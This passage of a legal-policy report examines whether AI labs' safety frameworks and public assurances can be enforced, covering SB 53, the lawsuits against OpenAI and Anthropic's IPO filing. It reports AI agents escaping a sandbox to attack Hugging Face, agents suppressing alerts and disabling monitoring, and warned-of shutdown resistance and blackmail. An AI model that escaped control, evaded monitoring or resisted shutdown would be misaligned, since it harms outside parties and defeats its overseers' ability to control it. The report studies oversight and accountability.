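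| The European Union's AI Act | The developer of a general-purpose model breached its duties intentionally or negligently | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### SB 53 and a company's own rules

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, test for those capabilities and apply safeguards. They must also follow that framework. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments under the framework.

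The law doesn't specify how strict the thresholds must be. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what ..." (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The ban on misleading statements covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk, about how it manages that risk and about whether it follows its framework. Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

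SB 53 lets a developer change its safety framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A company that expects a new model to fail one of its rules can therefore avoid a penalty for breach by loosening the rule before release and explaining why.

### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February and treated as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Fortune reported that month that the group alleged OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company's Preparedness Framework required for models with High cyber capability.

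OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed that this model lacked the latter. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but was confident that it had complied with the law.

Ambiguity gives OpenAI a reasonable defence, since nobody can show that a company broke a rule without establishing what the rule meant. But OpenAI wrote the rule alone, and courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A judge might do the same with a safety framework. If judges instead interpreted unclear frameworks in companies' favour, companies would have a reason to write them that way.

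The later complaint, in September, is about missing risk ratings. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI committed to assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and to give each danger a risk tier from one to three. Forlini reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contain no tiers.

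OpenAI replied that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its existing practices correspond to particular regulations. It had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework and placed Astra in the top category for cyberattacks. The missing tiers for cyberattacks and weapons may therefore be mostly a matter of labeling.

That doesn't help OpenAI with loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such rating. The company may have assigned a tier internally, in which case it followed its own process. But SB 53 also requires OpenAI to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under the framework, and the Midas Project has the better argument on that duty. Its complaint is weaker on manipulation, which the European Union's code of practice lists as a danger but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't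 mention.

Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, which is very little for a company of its size. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and he is not known to have brought a case under SB 53 over either complaint.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under laws older than SB 53. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute. These laws help the state because they don't require it to prove a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and they contain no exemption like SB 53's for reasonable statements made in good faith.

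The case arose from the attack on Hugging Face in July, when experimental OpenAI agents got out of a test environment. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how it tests such models.

| What OpenAI had assured the public, in the state's account | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
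| It tested models in sandboxes (isolated environments) secure enough to prevent damage outside | The environment was flawed, and OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing |
| It applied appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections that its public models have, and it broke its own internal policies |

Some of this conduct contradicts the assurances more clearly than the rest. A company can honestly describe a sandbox as secure and later discover that it wasn't. Testers also have good reason to remove safeguards, since they may need to know what a model can do without them.

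The missed warning signs are stronger evidence, because a company should know whether it is monitoring its own tests. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

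The state hasn't sufficiently explained its figure of 80 incidents. In the complaint, Bonta calls them losses of control, but in remarks quoted by The Vanguard USA (2026) he called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". An agent that reaches a website without permission is out of control in some sense, but may not have attacked anyone. OpenAI could clear this up by describing the incidents. Bonta opened his investigation in September and served a subpoena, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He complains that OpenAI answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

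OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found. He added that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. His claim that the problem is general has support. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

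That could help OpenAI against the charge that its practices were unfair, since a judge may compare them with those of other careful developers. It is a poor answer to the charge of deception, because if OpenAI told people that it watched its tests constantly and it didn't, its rivals' failures wouldn't make the statement true. OpenAI could argue instead that ordinary customers don't choose a chatbot because of how its maker isolates research models, so the statements didn't deceive them about anything that mattered to them.

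The state could also win without proving that OpenAI broke a promise, because only one of the four kinds of violation it alleges depends on what OpenAI said. TV3's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian report on the complaint, lists them as inadequate safety procedures, disregard for public safety, knowingly testing a dangerous product without supervision, and misleading statements.

Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from them, the Associated Press reports. He also seeks civil penalties. In an unrelated case, *People v. Hyundai*, his office described these penalties as mandatory for each act of unfair competition. The total depends on how a judge counts the acts. At a maximum of $2,500 per act, ten misleading statements would cost OpenAI at most $25,000, but if the judge counted each of a million Californians who read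 one, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication about its pelvic mesh implants.

No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations. He may have other leverage from an agreement that OpenAI signed in 2025, when it needed his approval to restructure. The agreement made some of OpenAI's security commitments binding, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety, according to a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If that account is right, Bonta could enforce those commitments without showing that they misled anyone.

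### Suits over assurances and suits over warnings

Other states have sued over ordinary product safety. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General accused OpenAI of falsely assuring ChatGPT users that the product was safe while putting speed and profit first. According to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, the state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) records that the state asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot.

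Four advocacy groups took the opposite approach in a private suit dated 12 November, four days before California's. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The groups treat the companies' warnings as true, citing, for example, Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". They argue that companies that give such warnings about their own products are acting unfairly by continuing to build them.

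Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, which is difficult if the main harm is a risk to everybody. The California Supreme Court made this somewhat easier for advocacy groups in 2023, when it held that an organisation can meet the requirement by diverting staff time to respond to the practice it objects to. The groups would still have to persuade a judge that building frontier AI is an unfair business practice, which is much harder than showing that a company misdescribed its tests.

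### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC has long treated companies' voluntary privacy policies as promises to consumers. No general federal law requires a company to have a privacy policy, but a company that publishes one and ignores it may be deceiving its customers. The same reasoning applies to a safety policy. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges a company with deceiving consumers, a first offence usually leads only to an order. Large fines come later, if the company breaks the order. Facebook, for instance, settled FTC charges about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement. An AI company could therefore break a safety promise once at little direct cost, but the resulting order would make the next breach much more expensive.

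On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The inquiry is not known to have led to charges against any company.

### What Anthropic told investors

Shareholders have stronger rights than customers in one respect. If the registration statement for a share sale contains an important falsehood, the company is liable to buyers even if the mistake was honest. Federal law protects many corporate forecasts that come with proper warnings, but not those made in initial public offerings.

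Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that models could "resist shutdown" or try to blackmail people to stay in operation. In an amendment on 10 November, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint.

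Statements like these make it very hard for a shareholder to claim later that Anthropic had guaranteed safety. The filing's commitments are also modest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its own next training run, which suggests that its legal documents may understate what it will do for safety.

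Courts also distinguish between ideals and facts. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders over the chief executive's violation of the ethics code he had promoted, because it considered the code aspirational. Courts would probably treat Amodei's talk of an "obsession with safety" the same way. His claim that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security problems is different because the number is either roughly right or wrong.

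Warnings can also mislead. In 2021, the same court let shareholders sue Google's parent company for presenting privacy failures as a mere possibility after it had discovered one. Anthropic warns in its filing that its models could gain access to other organisations' systems. Because this had already happened by July 2026, the warning would be misleading if it described the risk as purely hypothetical. But Anthropic had publicly disclosed those incidents, so a buyer would have trouble claiming not to have known about them.

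Securities law does not help a hospital or a user who relied on the same statements. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing includes little about risks to everyone else. He proposes a second prospectus to cover them.

### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, which is binding. For the most powerful models, signatories undertake to write a safety framework, carry it out and keep it up to date. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers for breaching the Act, though not merely for departing from the code. When it sets the amount of a fine, it must take the company's commitments under the code into account.

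A developer that refuses to sign the code must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does. The code also specifies in some detail what a framework should contain, so a signatory has less room than under SB 53 to comply by writing an undemanding one.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also imposed duties on AI developers, but they have not yet taken effect.

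### The incentive to promise less

If a company can be sued for breaking a promise, the safest promise for it is a weak one. Suppose a developer monitors 90% of its test runs and is choosing how to describe this:

- "We monitor every test run" is false. If the sentence is in its framework, the company also breaks SB 53 by not following it.
- "We aim to monitor every test run" is probably true, and a regulator would have to show that the company wasn't really trying.
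- "We may monitor test runs" is nearly impossible to breach, although it could still mislead if the company knew that it never monitored any.

The company does the same work in each case, but its lawyers will prefer the last sentence. That sentence gives recruits and customers less information and less reason to trust the company, so the company also has some commercial reason to say more.

It is hard to tell how far this has already happened. Eight weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Under the law, breaking such a promise could have brought a penalty for the first time. But Karnofsky had wanted the change since before the law passed, and the company's concern about competitors explains it at least as well as the law does.

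The later texts show no clear further retreat, since Anthropic has loosened some provisions and tightened others. The only heading in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that mentions "commitments" is for an appendix about competitors. Versions 3.1 (April 2026) and 3.4 (July 2026) keep the same main headings.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both keep separate documents for legal compliance, which is a better sign of legal caution. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring its Frontier Governance Framework, the company said that its Preparedness Framework is the one that actually guides its work. A company with two frameworks can put firm rules that are easy to meet in the one it files for legal compliance and keep its more ambitious plans in the other.

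Having two documents may protect a company less than it expects. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a regulator could argue that the second document counts too. The ban on misleading statements applies wherever the company makes them. Companies can also have innocent reasons for keeping two documents, since a regulator and a safety researcher need different information.

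Companies may also become less willing to disclose problems. Bonta based his case partly on what OpenAI had published about its own incidents, and the four advocacy groups based theirs partly on the companies' warnings. A lawyer who reads both complaints might reasonably advise a client to publish neither reassurances nor admissions. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring companies to publish risk summaries and report serious incidents to the state, and by exempting honest, reasonable statements from its ban.

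A company risks much less by signing a text that no law enforces. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. NPR describes the accord as nonbinding, while NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding". No regulator can fine a signatory merely for failing to appoint an auditor under the accord. But if a signatory falsely told its customers that an auditor had approved its controls, the FTC or a state attorney general could act against it for false advertising.
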